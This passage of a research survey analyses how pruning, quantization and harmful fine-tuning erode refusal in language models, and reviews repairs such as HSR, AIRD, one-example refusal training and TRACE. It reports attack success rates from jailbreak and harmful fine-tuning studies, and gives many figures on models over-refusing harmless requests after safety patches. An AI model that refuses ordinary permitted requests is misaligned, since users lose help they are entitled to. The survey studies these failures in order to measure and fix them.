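These results come from small models and one pruning criterion. With 100 prompts, a rate of 50% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 40% to 60%, so the gap between 99% and 50% is real, but many of the smaller differences may not be. The phrase search at first missed refusals with a curly apostrophe, which Llama uses, so the researchers fixed it and rescored the answers. One of them then labeled 240 responses without knowing which model had written them, and the labels matched the search results on 92%. The search missed 12% of the refusals,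 and 6% of the responses it flagged weren't refusals. Nobody judged whether the other answers to unsafe prompts were harmful, so some of the 50% that the safety-free Qwen "answered" may have been useless to an attacker.

### Putting removed weights back

When pruning removes individual weights instead of whole blocks, the weight matrix keeps its shape, so a developer who still has the original model can put some of the weights back. *Hierarchical Safety Realignment* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2025) does this without any training. Most of its tests use vision-language models, which take images as well as text and contain an ordinary language model. The researchers prune only the language model.

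HSR first finds the attention heads that matter for safety by suppressing one head at a time and measuring how much the model's internal activity on harmful requests changes. In the heads whose suppression causes the largest change, it scores each weight for safety, using harmful requests paired with refusals, and for usefulness, using ordinary requests paired with answers. It then restores the pruned weights that have a high safety score and a usefulness score that is not too low.

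Suppose pruning keeps the top 50% of weights by usefulness. With the settings used for one model, HSR restores removed weights that are in the top 35% for safety and the top 70% for usefulness. It would restore a weight that is 60% of the way down the usefulness ranking and 20% of the way down the safety ranking, but not one that is 80% of the way down the usefulness ranking, however much that weight matters for safety.

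The table shows results after Wanda removed half the weights. The vision-language rows give the average attack success rate (ASR) on two sets of harmful requests, 968 in total, and the text-only rows use 100 requests from AdvBench. Versions of Llama Guard judged the answers.

| Model | Original | Pruned | After HSR | Share of the loss recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 1.9% | 14.5% | 11.0% | 27% |
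| Qwen2-VL | 6.8% | 22.2% | 16.8% | 35% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 14.7% | 17.6% | 14.6% | 104% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 15.3% | 18.1% | 17.1% | 37% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3 | 12.9% | 17.7% | 17.0% | 15% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 2.7% | 9.0% | 7.9% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (text only) | 0% | 6% | 4% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (text only) | 4% | 23% | 19% | 21% |

HSR recovered between 15% and 37% of the lost safety in seven of the eight models. The exception was LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral, where pruning added only 28 harmful answers out of 968 and HSR removed 29. That result comes from the best of the settings that Li and colleagues tried on the same tests, and another setting recovered only 54% of the lost safety.

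In the text-only models, HSR restored only about 0.00015% of the removed weights, or roughly 5,000 out of more than three billion. (The paper's text gives a share about ten times as large as its table does.) The gains in these models were also small, at two and four answers out of 100. Even if no answer changed in the other direction, a gain of four has an exact p-value of 0.125 in McNemar's test, so it could easily be due to chance. Accuracy on a reading test fell by about one point in both models.

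Changing how the model was pruned lowered ASR more than repairing it afterward with HSR. When Li and colleagues pruned Qwen2.5-VL with SparseGPT instead of Wanda, its ASR was 3.1% without any repair, compared with 11.0% for Wanda with HSR. Its average score on two usefulness tests was 1.3 points lower than with Wanda. Removing 40% of Qwen2-VL's weights instead of 50% lowered its ASR from 22.2% to 10.7%, while applying HSR at 50% lowered it only to 16.8%.

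Part of HSR's effect may come from making answers more readable rather than restoring refusals. At 60% pruning, it raised Qwen2-VL's average usefulness score from 48 to 63 but lowered its ASR by only 1.4 points. If Llama Guard rates some broken answers as unsafe, as it did for the fine-tuned Qwen, more readable answers alone could lower the ASR. Li and colleagues also didn't test whether HSR makes models refuse harmless requests.

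### Why pruned models may lose more than quantized ones

Chhabra and Khalili attribute the greater damage from pruning to a larger change in the refusal direction. They searched many layers and token positions for the direction that controlled refusal best. The layer and token position of the best direction stayed the same in quantized models but changed in four of the five pruned ones. In magnitude-pruned Llama-2-7B, it moved from layer 14 to layer 12 and from the last token of the prompt to the fifth from the end.

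That move complicates the comparison, because directions taken from different places may differ even within one unpruned model. The place stayed the same in only one pruned model, a Llama-3-8B calibrated on ordinary instructions, and its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.90 to the original. For quantized Llama-3-8B, the similarity was 0.99. Pruning still changed the direction more than quantization did, but the difference is much smaller than the lowest pruned value of 0.34 suggests.

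The size of the change also doesn't predict which pruned model is safer. Calibrating on harmful requests with refusals changed the direction more than calibrating on ordinary instructions did in both Llama-2 (a similarity of 0.35 versus 0.54) and Llama-3 (0.73 versus 0.90), yet the models calibrated on refusals were as safe or safer in every test. Chhabra and Khalili relied on earlier work for the ASR of quantized models rather than measuring it. Their data are consistent with pruning disturbing refusal more than quantization does, but they don't establish that the changed direction causes the loss of safety.

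Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, found a similar contrast in a different part of the model. They compared features (patterns of activation with a consistent meaning) in the image encoders of original and compressed models. In LLaVA, 92% of the features were common to the original and pruned models, compared with 76% for the original and 4-bit models. But the common features changed direction more after pruning, with an average similarity to the original of 0.47, compared with 0.73 in the 4-bit model. The images tested recognition of colors and sizes, so these features are not directly connected to refusal. The researchers also report a sharp drop in genuine refusals after pruning.

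### Strengthening the refusal direction

Chhabra and Khalili's repair, called AIRD, uses the original model's refusal direction r to change the pruned model. In the layer where r was found, it replaces each output matrix W with

W + α r rᵀW.

The layer adds the output of the matrix W to the model's activations. AIRD's added term multiplies the part of that output along r by 1 + α|r|², where |r| is the length of r. With an α of 0.02 and a length of 5, the factor is 1 + 0.02 × 25 = 1.5, so an output of 2 along r becomes 3 and an output of −2 becomes −3. AIRD can therefore strengthen the difference between harmful and harmless requests if the layer's outputs for them still have different signs along r, but not if pruning has removed that signal from the output.

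The results are mixed. Chhabra and Khalili report relative changes, which give the following rates when applied to the pruned models' ASRs.

| Pruned model | Test | Original | Pruned | After AIRD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2, Wanda, ordinary calibration | adversarial suffixes | 9% | 24% | 14% |
| Llama-2, magnitude pruning | plain requests | 16% | 60% | 48% |
| Llama-2, magnitude pruning | adversarial suffixes | 9% | 35% | 30% |

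AIRD recovered about two thirds of the loss in the first row, but only about a quarter in the second and a fifth in the third. The reported 18.4% fall in a pruned Llama-3's ASR on plain requests doesn't fit the test, because the ASR was only 1% before the repair. With 100 prompts, that is one answer, and a count of one can't fall by 18.4%. All of these scores depend on matching refusal phrases.

The repaired models' accuracy on five general tests changed by at most two points, but those tests don't include harmless requests that sound dangerous. AIRD also undoes some of the compression, because the term it adds to a layer fills in zeros that pruning created there.

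### Repair before or after pruning?

A developer could also train the original model before pruning it. Salim and colleagues compared how the two orders affected general abilities when the training was distillation from a larger model, Gemma 3 12B. Pruning first gave better results in 31 of 45 comparisons, but its average advantage was only 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The order may have mattered so little because the distillation had little effect. Even with the best data, it raised the average score of pruned models by only 0.010. The run used 1.5 million tokens with a very low learning rate and large batches, so it probably made only a few dozen updates, while Dhoka and colleagues made hundreds. A stronger recovery run might show a larger difference between the orders.

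Pruning before patching seems safer for refusal, although neither study tested the order. Pruning can damage an existing patch, while a patch trained afterwards can adapt to the parts that remain. Ordinary instructions probably belong in the training data too. In Salim and colleagues' experiments, they helped more than math problems did, mostly by improving instruction following. Retraining the pruned model on ordinary data first, then testing refusal again before adding safety data, would show how much refusal returns without safety data. With Qwen, this might have avoided teaching the model to refuse half of the harmless prompts.

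## How few examples and steps restore refusal?

The smallest published repair trains on a single harmful question and its refusal for ten updates. In models that had lost almost all their refusals through harmful fine-tuning, it restored refusal rates to their original level or higher, but a second research group got much weaker results from the same repair. There seems to be no comparable count of examples and updates for models damaged only by compression.

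### Examples, updates, tokens and hours

A repair with ten examples can take ten updates or a thousand, because

updates = examples × passes / batch size,

where the batch size is the number of examples behind each update. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, trained seven open models on 80 harmful requests with refusals and 80 ordinary instructions with answers. They made three passes with a batch size of 8, which gives

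160 × 3 / 8 = 60 updates.

With a limit of 1,024 tokens per example, the run processed at most 480 × 1,024 = 491,520 tokens, and probably far fewer, because the refusals were short. At 3,000 tokens per second, a reasonable speed for an 8-billion-parameter model on a data-center GPU, even the maximum would take less than three minutes, or 0.05 GPU hours. The 80 harmful requests shared eight refusal texts, so the data were less varied than if each request had its own.

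These models had no compression damage. The researchers trained the adapters on 4-bit copies but merged them into 16-bit weights for testing. They wanted to know whether training on written refusals would also stop a model from fetching a web page to help with a harmful request. The table shows how often each model called the web tool on 296 new harmful requests and on harmless requests to summarize the same pages.

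| Model | Harmful requests, before | After | Harmless requests, before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.3% | 50.7% | 100% | 99.0% |
| Hermes-3-8B | 84.5% | 29.7% | 99.7% | 94.9% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 89.9% | 28.4% | 100% | 95.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64.2% | 28.0% | 100% | 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.6% | 99.0% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 7.8% | 0% | 95.3% | 0% |

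Sixty updates can change a model's behavior, but not always in the intended way. Granite and Mistral-7B stopped using the tool, while Qwen produced repeated tool-call tokens. This may be because the training data contained no tool calls. Nawal and colleagues used one recipe and one random seed per model, so the failures might disappear with a lower learning rate.

The rate at which the trained models refused in writing is not reported, and fewer tool calls don't necessarily mean more refusals. Before training, Mistral-7B didn't call the tool on 273 harmful requests but gave harmful answers to 64.5% of those requests.

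### One example, ten updates

In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) repaired five models that fine-tuning had made unsafe. They collected 256 harmful questions in 11 categories and had Llama-2-7B-Chat write the refusals. They then searched for the example that would do most to restore the original model's behavior on harmful prompts while preserving the fine-tuned model's behavior on its task. The selected example paired the question "How can I bypass system security checks?" with a two-sentence refusal.

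Ten passes through one example make ten updates. The training took about 0.02 GPU hours, a little over a minute, which apparently doesn't include the search. OpenAI's fine-tuning service requires at least ten examples, so GPT-4.1 received ten. The table shows the ASR, as scored by the HarmBench classifier, on 330 harmful instructions after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples and after the repair.

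| Model | Original | After harmful fine-tuning | After repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.0% | 95.2% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4.1 (ten examples) | 0.0% | 96.4% | 0.0% |

The repair lowered ASR just as far after fine-tuning on 1,000 harmful examples. It also worked when the harmful training data included the repair question paired with a harmful answer. In models fine-tuned to write database queries, solve math problems or summarize conversations, task scores fell by at most 0.3 points.

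Three of the repaired models complied with fewer harmful requests than the original models had, so the example may have made them more cautious in general. Zhang and colleagues did not test them on harmless requests that sound dangerous.

The choice of example made some difference. A refusal to write malware reduced Llama-2's ASR from 95.2% to 16.4%, and a refusal to give personal financial advice reduced it to 15.2%. Three examples about harm in general reduced it to between 0% and 0.3%.

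One test casts doubt on the researchers' conclusion that the meaning of the refusal is what counts. From another dataset, the search picked an example in which the user writes "Tell me something bad" and the assistant replies that it doesn't understand the question. This reply isn't really a refusal, but training on it also reduced the ASR of both Llama models to zero. Training on any short reply that doesn't comply may be enough to stop the models from complying with harmful requests. Training on a harmless question with a short, helpful answer would have been a useful control.

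Adding more safety examples improved safety only slightly and noticeably lowered the accuracy of database queries. But if every run made ten passes over its data, more examples probably also meant more updates, so the experiment doesn't show which caused the decline.

### The low-rank explanation

Zhang and colleagues explain the result with the gradient of the loss on a safety example. For a weight matrix, the gradient is a matrix of the same size. Singular value decomposition splits it into simple rank-one pieces with sizes σ₁, σ₂ and so on, from largest to smallest. The share of the gradient in the top k pieces is

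(σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …).

If the pieces have sizes 4, 2 and 1, the largest has 16/21, or 76%, of the total of the squared sizes. In the four open models, the top 20 pieces had between 86% and 95%, although the matrices have thousands of rows and columns. The gradient of one general refusal also overlapped strongly with the average gradient over the whole safety set, scoring 0.75 to 0.94 out of 1. Zhang and colleagues infer that different refusals push the weights in nearly the same few directions, so one example can replace many.

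These measurements need a comparison with harmless text. Each token contributes one rank-one piece to a matrix's gradient, so any text of 30 tokens has a gradient of rank at most 30, whatever it is about. The overlap score could also be high for an unrelated sentence, because the average over 256 examples may cover most of the available directions. The paper says the safety directions are nearly opposite to those of harmful training, which would explain the repair much better, but it gives no measurement of this.

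Zhang and colleagues provide stronger evidence by editing the weights directly. They subtracted only the top components of the safety gradient, scaled by a factor α, from the fine-tuned weights. Twenty components were enough to restore refusal. For Llama-2, the edit worked with α between about 1.0 and 1.2. The attack success rate stayed fairly high when α was below 0.8, and the model began to refuse harmless requests when α was above 1.2.

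They also prove that the number of updates needed depends on the effective rank of the loss's curvature, not the model's size. Consistent with this, Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters all recovered within ten passes. But the theorem concerns the loss on the training example, so it can explain why a model quickly learns to refuse that request, but not why it then refuses 330 others.

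### A retest with weaker results

In *TRACE*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) tried the one-example repair on two models as a baseline for their own method. They fine-tuned all the weights for five passes on harmful examples, sometimes mixed with a useful task. The table shows how often a safety classifier rated the models' answers to harmful prompts as safe.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama-3.1-8B, no repair | One example | TRACE | Qwen3.5-9B, no repair | One example | TRACE |
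| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 harmful | 18% | 100% | 100% | 3% | 36% | 100% |
| 500 harmful | 10% | 67% | 100% | 5% | 53% | 100% |
| 1,000 harmful | 11% | 13% | 100% | 2% | 2% | 100% |
| 500 harmful and summaries | 11% | 47% | 100% | 2% | 24% | 98% |
| 500 harmful and database queries | 20% | 35% | 98% | 4% | 7% | 94% |
| 500 harmful and math | 12% | 33% | 100% | 1% | 40% | 100% |

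One example fully restored safety in only one of the twelve cases. It also reduced task accuracy from 81% to 19% in a Llama model fine-tuned only on database queries. In the other eleven task tests, accuracy changed by no more than about one percentage point.

The two groups used different harmful data and test prompts, and possibly different training settings. Researchers also have less reason to tune a competing method than their own. But the perfect score in the first row suggests that Li and colleagues implemented the repair correctly, so the most likely explanation is that ten small updates can't always reverse deeper damage. When they trained the Qwen model on the 100 harmful examples for 30 passes instead of five, 23% of its responses were safe after the repair, down from 36%.

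TRACE uses far more data to make one patch for many fine-tuned models. Its training alternates between two updates. One damages the model with harmful and ordinary examples, and the other trains a rank-64 adapter to make the damaged model refuse. The adapter learns from 5,000 harmful prompts, all paired with the same one-sentence refusal, and 5,000 ordinary instructions. Ten passes took 1,245 seconds on a machine with eight GPUs, or up to 2.8 GPU hours. Adding the finished adapter to a user's model takes less than a second.

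TRACE evidently works on new models because its adapter is trained on many degrees of damage, not just because of the number of examples. When the researchers trained the adapter on the same refusals but used only the undamaged model, just 16% of a fine-tuned model's answers were safe, compared with 9.6% without a patch. Training only on the final damaged state did no better than no patch. A developer with a single compressed model can avoid the need for this range of damage by training the patch on that model.

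The longer run needed ordinary instructions in the adapter's training data. Without them, the model repeated the same tokens, and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell from 68.3% to 24.7%, roughly the score for guessing. The classifier rated only 5% of these answers safe, again counting gibberish as harmful. The one-example repair uses no ordinary instructions, perhaps because ten updates are too few to cause this kind of collapse.

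### Choosing the examples

A few hundred safety examples already seemed sufficient in 2023. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues greatly reduced harmful answers by mixing that many into ordinary instruction data, where they made up about 3% of the total. Their models had never learned to refuse, so this was initial safety training rather than restoring lost refusals.

Careful selection might reduce the number of examples further. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, studied models that reason at length before answering. They trained a linear classifier to predict refusal from a model's activations. In poorly aligned models, the predicted probability of refusal stayed high through most of the reasoning, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. The models seemed to detect that the request was harmful but complied anyway.

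For each example, the researchers measured how far the estimate fell from its peak during the reasoning to its value at the end. They trained all the weights for one pass on the 700 examples with the largest drops, out of 40,000. At a batch size of 4, that takes 175 updates, compared with 10,000 for the full collection.

| Training data | ASR, 8B model | ASR, 7B model | MMLU-Pro, 8B model | MMLU-Pro, 7B model |
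| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 32.0% | 31.2% | 42.7% | 45.4% |
| 700 with the largest drops | 5.0% | 3.0% | 41.7% | 44.7% |
| 5,600 chosen by a safety classifier | 4.0% | 1.5% | 40.8% | 43.7% |
| All 40,000 | 2.5% | 1.0% | 40.7% | 42.9% |

The ASR figures are for plain harmful requests from JailbreakBench, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU. The 700 examples achieved about 90% of the reduction in ASR and preserved slightly more general ability. But Yin and colleagues report no test with 700 random examples, so the selection may have contributed little.

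A developer can select examples more directly by running the original and compressed models on the same prompts, then training the compressed model on those that only the original refuses. Kaya's test of Qwen2.5-3B would have supplied 68 such prompts. Some of those differences would be due to chance, so the developer should measure the repair on other prompts.

### Would compression damage respond in the same way?

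*Safety at One Shot*, *TRACE* and *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff* don't test any quantized or pruned models. Quantized models may be easier to repair than the fine-tuned ones, because most lose only a few percentage points of refusal, while the fine-tuned models had lost nearly all of it. The refusal direction also usually survives quantization, so a small shift along it might be enough to restore refusal.

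However, harmful fine-tuning damages a model in a consistent way, by teaching it to comply with almost any request. Training on a single refusal works directly against that habit. Rounding isn't optimized to produce any particular behavior, and in Kaya's tests it shifted the answers to different prompts in opposite directions. A general push toward refusal could restore the original refusal rate while making the model refuse harmless requests it used to answer. If so, matching the original model on each prompt might take hundreds of examples, even where one example restores the overall refusal rate.

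A very brief patch may also be too small to survive rounding. Adam normally changes a weight by no more than about the learning rate per update, so ten updates at the one-example repair's learning rate of 0.00002 would move a weight by up to about 0.0002. In a 4-bit group whose weights span 0.1, half the gap between adjacent values is 0.1 / 15 / 2 = 0.0033. Rounding would therefore erase a patch this small unless the developer kept it as a separate adapter.

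It is harder to predict how much training a pruned model needs. A few refusal examples might be enough if the model still writes coherently, but one that has lost the ability to follow instructions needs fine-tuning on more than refusals.

### Ten examples or 200,000?

Q-resafe could have shown how few examples and steps restore refusal in quantized models, but its example count is unclear. Chen and colleagues describe the harmless training data as ten samples from UltraChat in one place and as one pass through UltraChat 200k, a collection of about 200,000 conversations, in another. Q-resafe would be the only very brief repair of quantized models on record if it used ten samples, but a pass through the full collection wouldn't be brief.

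Other details don't resolve the conflict. Selecting weights again every 1,000 updates makes sense only in a run much longer than the 50 updates that ten samples would allow. But the reported 1.2 GPU hours (4,320 seconds) would allow only 0.02 seconds for each of 200,000 conversations, which is implausibly fast for a 7-billion-parameter model, or 86 seconds for each of 50 updates, which is implausibly slow. The actual number of samples may lie in between, or the time may come from a different run.

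### The budgets side by side

The table compares these repairs with four from earlier sections. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Repair | Damage | Distinct examples | Updates | Tokens | GPU hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang and colleagues | harmful fine-tuning | 1 | 10 | under 1,000 | 0.02 |
| SafeSteer | none | 100 prompts | about 25 | – | – |
| Nawal and colleagues | none | 160 | 60 | under 0.5 million | about 0.05 or less |
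| Yin and colleagues | weak safety after reasoning training | 700 | 175 | under 11.5 million | – |
| ROPD | harmful fine-tuning | 1,500 | – | – | about 0.25 |
| TRACE | harmful fine-tuning | 10,000 | – | – | up to 2.8 |
| AIRD | pruning | 256 prompts | 0 | – | – |
| Healing by Dhoka and colleagues | pruning | up to 6,000 | 239–371 | 1 million | – |
| Q-resafe | quantization, often with fine-tuning | 10 or about 200,000 | up to 50, or far more | – | 1.2 |

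The token figures for Zhang, Nawal and Yin are estimated from example length or the maximum length allowed, and the GPU time for Nawal is based on the assumed speed above. ROPD's figure is based on its 15 minutes and an assumed single GPU.

The budgets led to different results. AIRD recovered only part of the lost refusals, while healing also restored other abilities. All the small training budgets with a clear count come from models without compression damage.

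### An experiment on compressed models

To find the fewest distinct refusal examples and training updates that restore refusal in compressed models, researchers would have to vary the two numbers separately. They could start with one aligned model and make four compressed versions, for example two quantized to 4 and 3 bits and two with 30% and 50% of the weights removed. Each version's refusal rate should have fallen by at least ten percentage points, and each should still write coherently.

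Every training run would take 250 updates with a batch size of 8. Half of each batch would be refusals drawn from a set of 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 examples, and the other half would be harmless prompts with the original model's answers. A fifth condition would use only harmless prompts, to test whether a model can recover without refusals. Testing after 10, 50 and 250 updates would show the effect of training length. Five random seeds, each with a different draw of examples, would show how much the results vary by chance. The results should include the worst seed as well as the average, since training on single examples in Zhang and colleagues' test left attack success rates from 0% to 16.4%.

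The patch could also be applied to two other versions of the model as controls. If it raises the refusal rate of the uncompressed original too, some of the apparent repair is extra caution. Testing it on a copy that harmful fine-tuning has damaged to a similar degree would show whether compression damage takes more examples to repair than fine-tuning damage.

Training six model versions on five sets of examples with five seeds each takes 150 runs. At 200 tokens per example and 3,000 tokens per second, the training would take under six GPU hours. Testing each run three times on 1,000 harmful and 500 harmless prompts from other datasets would take about 19 more GPU hours, with 200-token answers generated at 2,000 tokens per second. If refusal levels off after one to ten examples, the model probably only needed a general increase in its tendency to refuse. If refusal keeps improving up to 1,000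 examples, compression probably damaged it differently for different kinds of request.

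## Does the repaired model refuse the right requests?

A short patch may simply make a model refuse more often. This repairs the model only if the extra refusals are for harmful requests that it began answering because of compression. The patched model may refuse harmless requests, or still answer harmful ones that differ from the examples used in the patch.

The same model can refuse safe requests and answer unsafe ones. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) gives XSTest results for a model fine-tuned on harmful requests paired with fixed refusals. It refused 23 of the 250 safe prompts (9.2%) and answered 48 of the 200 unsafe ones (24%). The fine-tuning was ordinary safety training, not repair after compression.

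Over-refusal figures for compressed models are rare. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026), an 8-bit Mistral-7B gave unsafe answers to 20.7% of harmful requests. One safety method reduced that rate to nearly zero, but the model then refused 48.3% of the harmless requests in JailbreakBench. Some Mistral models refuse few harmful requests even before compression, so quantization may not have caused the unsafe answers.

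### One harmful request in a thousand

Suppose that one request in 1,000 is harmful, and that a patched model refuses 95% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones. A million requests then bring

0.95 × 1,000 = 950 correct refusals and

0.05 × 999,000 = 49,950 wrong ones.

Fewer than 2% of the model's refusals are correct. If a stronger patch raised the refusal rates to 97% for harmful requests and 6% for harmless ones, the model would refuse 20 more harmful requests and 9,990 more harmless ones. The balanced score would still rise, from 0.95 to 0.955. Some harmful requests are dangerous enough to justify this tradeoff, but a developer should know about it before choosing the patch.

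The 5% in this example is a rate on ordinary traffic, which the usual over-refusal tests don't measure. XSTest contains safe prompts written to sound dangerous, with unsafe prompts for contrast. JailbreakBench has a harmless set in the same format as its harmful one. OR-Bench contains 80,000 automatically generated prompts that models tend to refuse wrongly, and its hard subset keeps those that strong models still refuse. These sets find faults efficiently because nearly every prompt is a difficult case.

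If 1% of harmless traffic resembled XSTest, a model that refused 5% of that traffic and no other harmless requests would wrongly refuse about 500 of a million requests, instead of 49,950. But a model that had also begun to refuse everyday questions could have the same XSTest score, so developers also need to test many ordinary requests. A model that refuses none of 250 prompts could still have a true refusal rate of up to 1.2%, or about 12,000 wrong refusals per million requests. Lowering that upper limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts without a refusal.

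### How harmless words become triggers

Suppose a training example pairs a refusal with a request to explain the steps for breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents from an office. Training makes refusal more likely given the whole request, including "explain the steps", the cabinet and the office. The example doesn't identify which part was harmful. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, call the harmless parts refusal triggers.

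To test the idea, they had GPT-4o rewrite harmful training requests as harmless ones, keeping as much of the content as possible. The filing-cabinet request became a question about getting into the cabinet legally. They kept a rewrite only if GPT-4o would answer it. GPT-4o then paraphrased each trigger at three levels of distance. The most distant version of the filing-cabinet trigger is only about how to obtain documents from an office safely.

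The training loss was

L = α × (loss on refusals) + (1 − α) × (loss on helpful answers to harmless prompts),

so an α of 1 means training on refusals alone. The researchers fine-tuned an "uncensored" Llama-3-8B, which complied with most harmful requests before training, and an ordinary Llama-2-7B-Chat. Neither model had compression damage. For Llama-2, each training refusal followed a short compliant opening, to teach the model to recover from one. The table shows how often the models refused the harmless rewrites.

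| Harmless prompts | Llama-3, before | α = 1 | α = 0.2 | Llama-2, before | α = 1 | α = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Triggers | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% | 22.2% | 94.7% | 66.9% |
| Close paraphrases | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% | 16.6% | 94.4% | 66.1% |
| Looser paraphrases | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% | 14.9% | 92.0% | 62.3% |
| Distant paraphrases | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% | 3.2% | 61.9% | 31.7% |

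After training on refusals alone, Llama-3 refused nearly everything in the table, so that column is little help in judging the effect of particular triggers. The other columns fit the theory better, since refusals become less common as the prompts become less similar to the training requests. Part of that decline existed before training, however, as the untrained Llama-2 refused 22% of the triggers and only 3% of the distant paraphrases. Training with an α of 0.2 added 45 percentage points for the triggers and 29 for the distant paraphrases.

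Activations show a similar pattern. Xue and colleagues compared the patched Llama-2's activations for each query in Koala, a set of ordinary user requests, with its activations for the triggers. The queries the model refused were closer to their nearest triggers than the ones it answered.

Training only on disguised harmful requests may cause even broader over-refusal. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes adapters trained this way. An 8-billion-parameter model's refusal rate on ordinary harmless prompts rose from 4.5% to between 32% and 36%, and a 3-billion-parameter model's rose from 5.1% to between 44% and 55%. On harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak, the larger model's refusal rate rose from between 20% and 22% to between 74% and 84%. A control adapter changed the larger model's refusal rate on ordinary prompts by only 0.2 points, so the increase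 came from the training data, not from adapter training in general.

### Harmless examples that resemble the harmful ones

The usual remedy is to add harmless prompts with helpful answers. Xue and colleagues argue that these prompts work best when they resemble the harmful examples, and they used the triggers themselves as prompts. The next table compares versions of the uncensored Llama-3 trained on the same harmful data plus either 248 trigger-matched examples or about 22,000 Alpaca instructions.

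| Test | Before training | With Alpaca | With trigger-matched examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusals, Koala | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| Refusals, JailbreakBench harmless set | 10.0% | 96.0% | 56.0% |
| Refusals, school math problems | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Refusals, SQL questions | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| Refusals, OR-Bench hard set | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| ASR, SORRY-Bench | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |
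| ASR, JailbreakBench harmful set | 80.0% | 0% | 3.0% |
| ASR, HEx-PHI | 84.6% | 0% | 2.1% |

The trigger-matched examples clearly helped, though they slightly reduced safety. In the last column, the same model refused 1% of math problems and 59% of the OR-Bench prompts, so an over-refusal rate depends heavily on the test.

The Alpaca result is a strange baseline, though. The model refused 96% of school math problems, which triggers don't explain because these problems have little in common with harmful requests. It seems to have learned to refuse almost everything despite 22,000 helpful examples, possibly because training gave equal time to the two datasets and so repeated each refusal many times but used each Alpaca answer at most once. If so, a better mixture of ordinary instructions might have achieved much of the same improvement.

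Another comparison supports the researchers' claim more directly. When they replaced the trigger-matched examples with paraphrases, refusals on Koala rose from 21% to 55% for the looser paraphrases and 60% for the distant ones. The attack success rate on SORRY-Bench fell from 8.0% to 3.5% and 4.2%, respectively, so the model again became more cautious overall.

In the paper's tables, the refusal rate on harmless prompts after the remedy was above its original level in 16 of 20 cases, equal to it in two and below it in two. These cases cover four combinations of model and training method, each tested on five sets of harmless prompts. The paper's text nevertheless claims that the remedy reduced these refusals to below their original level. The paper measured both over-refusal and attack success with the same search for refusal phrases, so a polite refusal without a stock phrase would count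 as an answer in both. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) warns that such searches undercount refusals in fine-tuned models, by an amount that varies with each model's style.

### Why correct examples may not be enough

Even with a helpful answer for every harmless look-alike, the refusal examples can pull the look-alikes along. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, trace this to the gradients. For a harmless prompt x, they define the refusal margin as

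m = log p(refusal | x) − log p(helpful answer | x).

Let ḡ be the average gradient on the harmful examples, and let g_r and g_h be the gradients for refusing x and for answering it. One update on the harmful examples with learning rate η changes the margin by about

η × (g_r · ḡ − g_h · ḡ).

If the two products are 0.6 and 0.2 and the learning rate is 0.01, each update increases the margin by 0.004. After 250 such updates, the margin has grown by 1, which multiplies the odds of a refusal by 2.7. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the gradients on harmful examples aligned more closely with the gradients for refusing look-alikes than with those for answering them. The gradients on harmful examples resembled one another and lay mostly in a few directions, so their effects added up. Gradients on harmless examples varied more.

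The one-example repair seems to rely on the same overlap between refusals, so what makes it so brief may also make it imprecise.

A method called GOAL finds the main directions of the gradients from harmful prompts and removes them from the updates on look-alikes, which are harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. If the refusal direction is (1, 0) and a look-alike's gradient is (3, 4), GOAL uses (0, 4), which still teaches the model to answer that prompt. GOAL leaves the harmful gradients unchanged, so training on harmful prompts can still push the model to refuse look-alikes. A second loss therefore separates the final activations for the two groups, which overlapped more in deep layers than at layer 13.

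Chen, Hao and colleagues report relative improvements of up to 14% for over-refusal and 1.2% for safety over the second-best method. They didn't work with compressed models. Their method needs a separate gradient for each example, which would be practical for a patch with a few hundred examples.

### Other ways to limit over-refusal

Training on the original model's answers keeps the repaired model answering harmless requests only if the original answers them. Uniform healing made a pruned Qwen copy its over-refusing teacher. With one prompt template, Strauss and colleagues' teacher refused 32% of harmless requests, while the student refused only 10%. SafeSteer avoided copying over-refusal even with a teacher that refused nearly every harmless instruction, because the student learned from it only on harmful prompts. Developers can also remove the original's refusals of harmless prompts from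 its answers before training on them.

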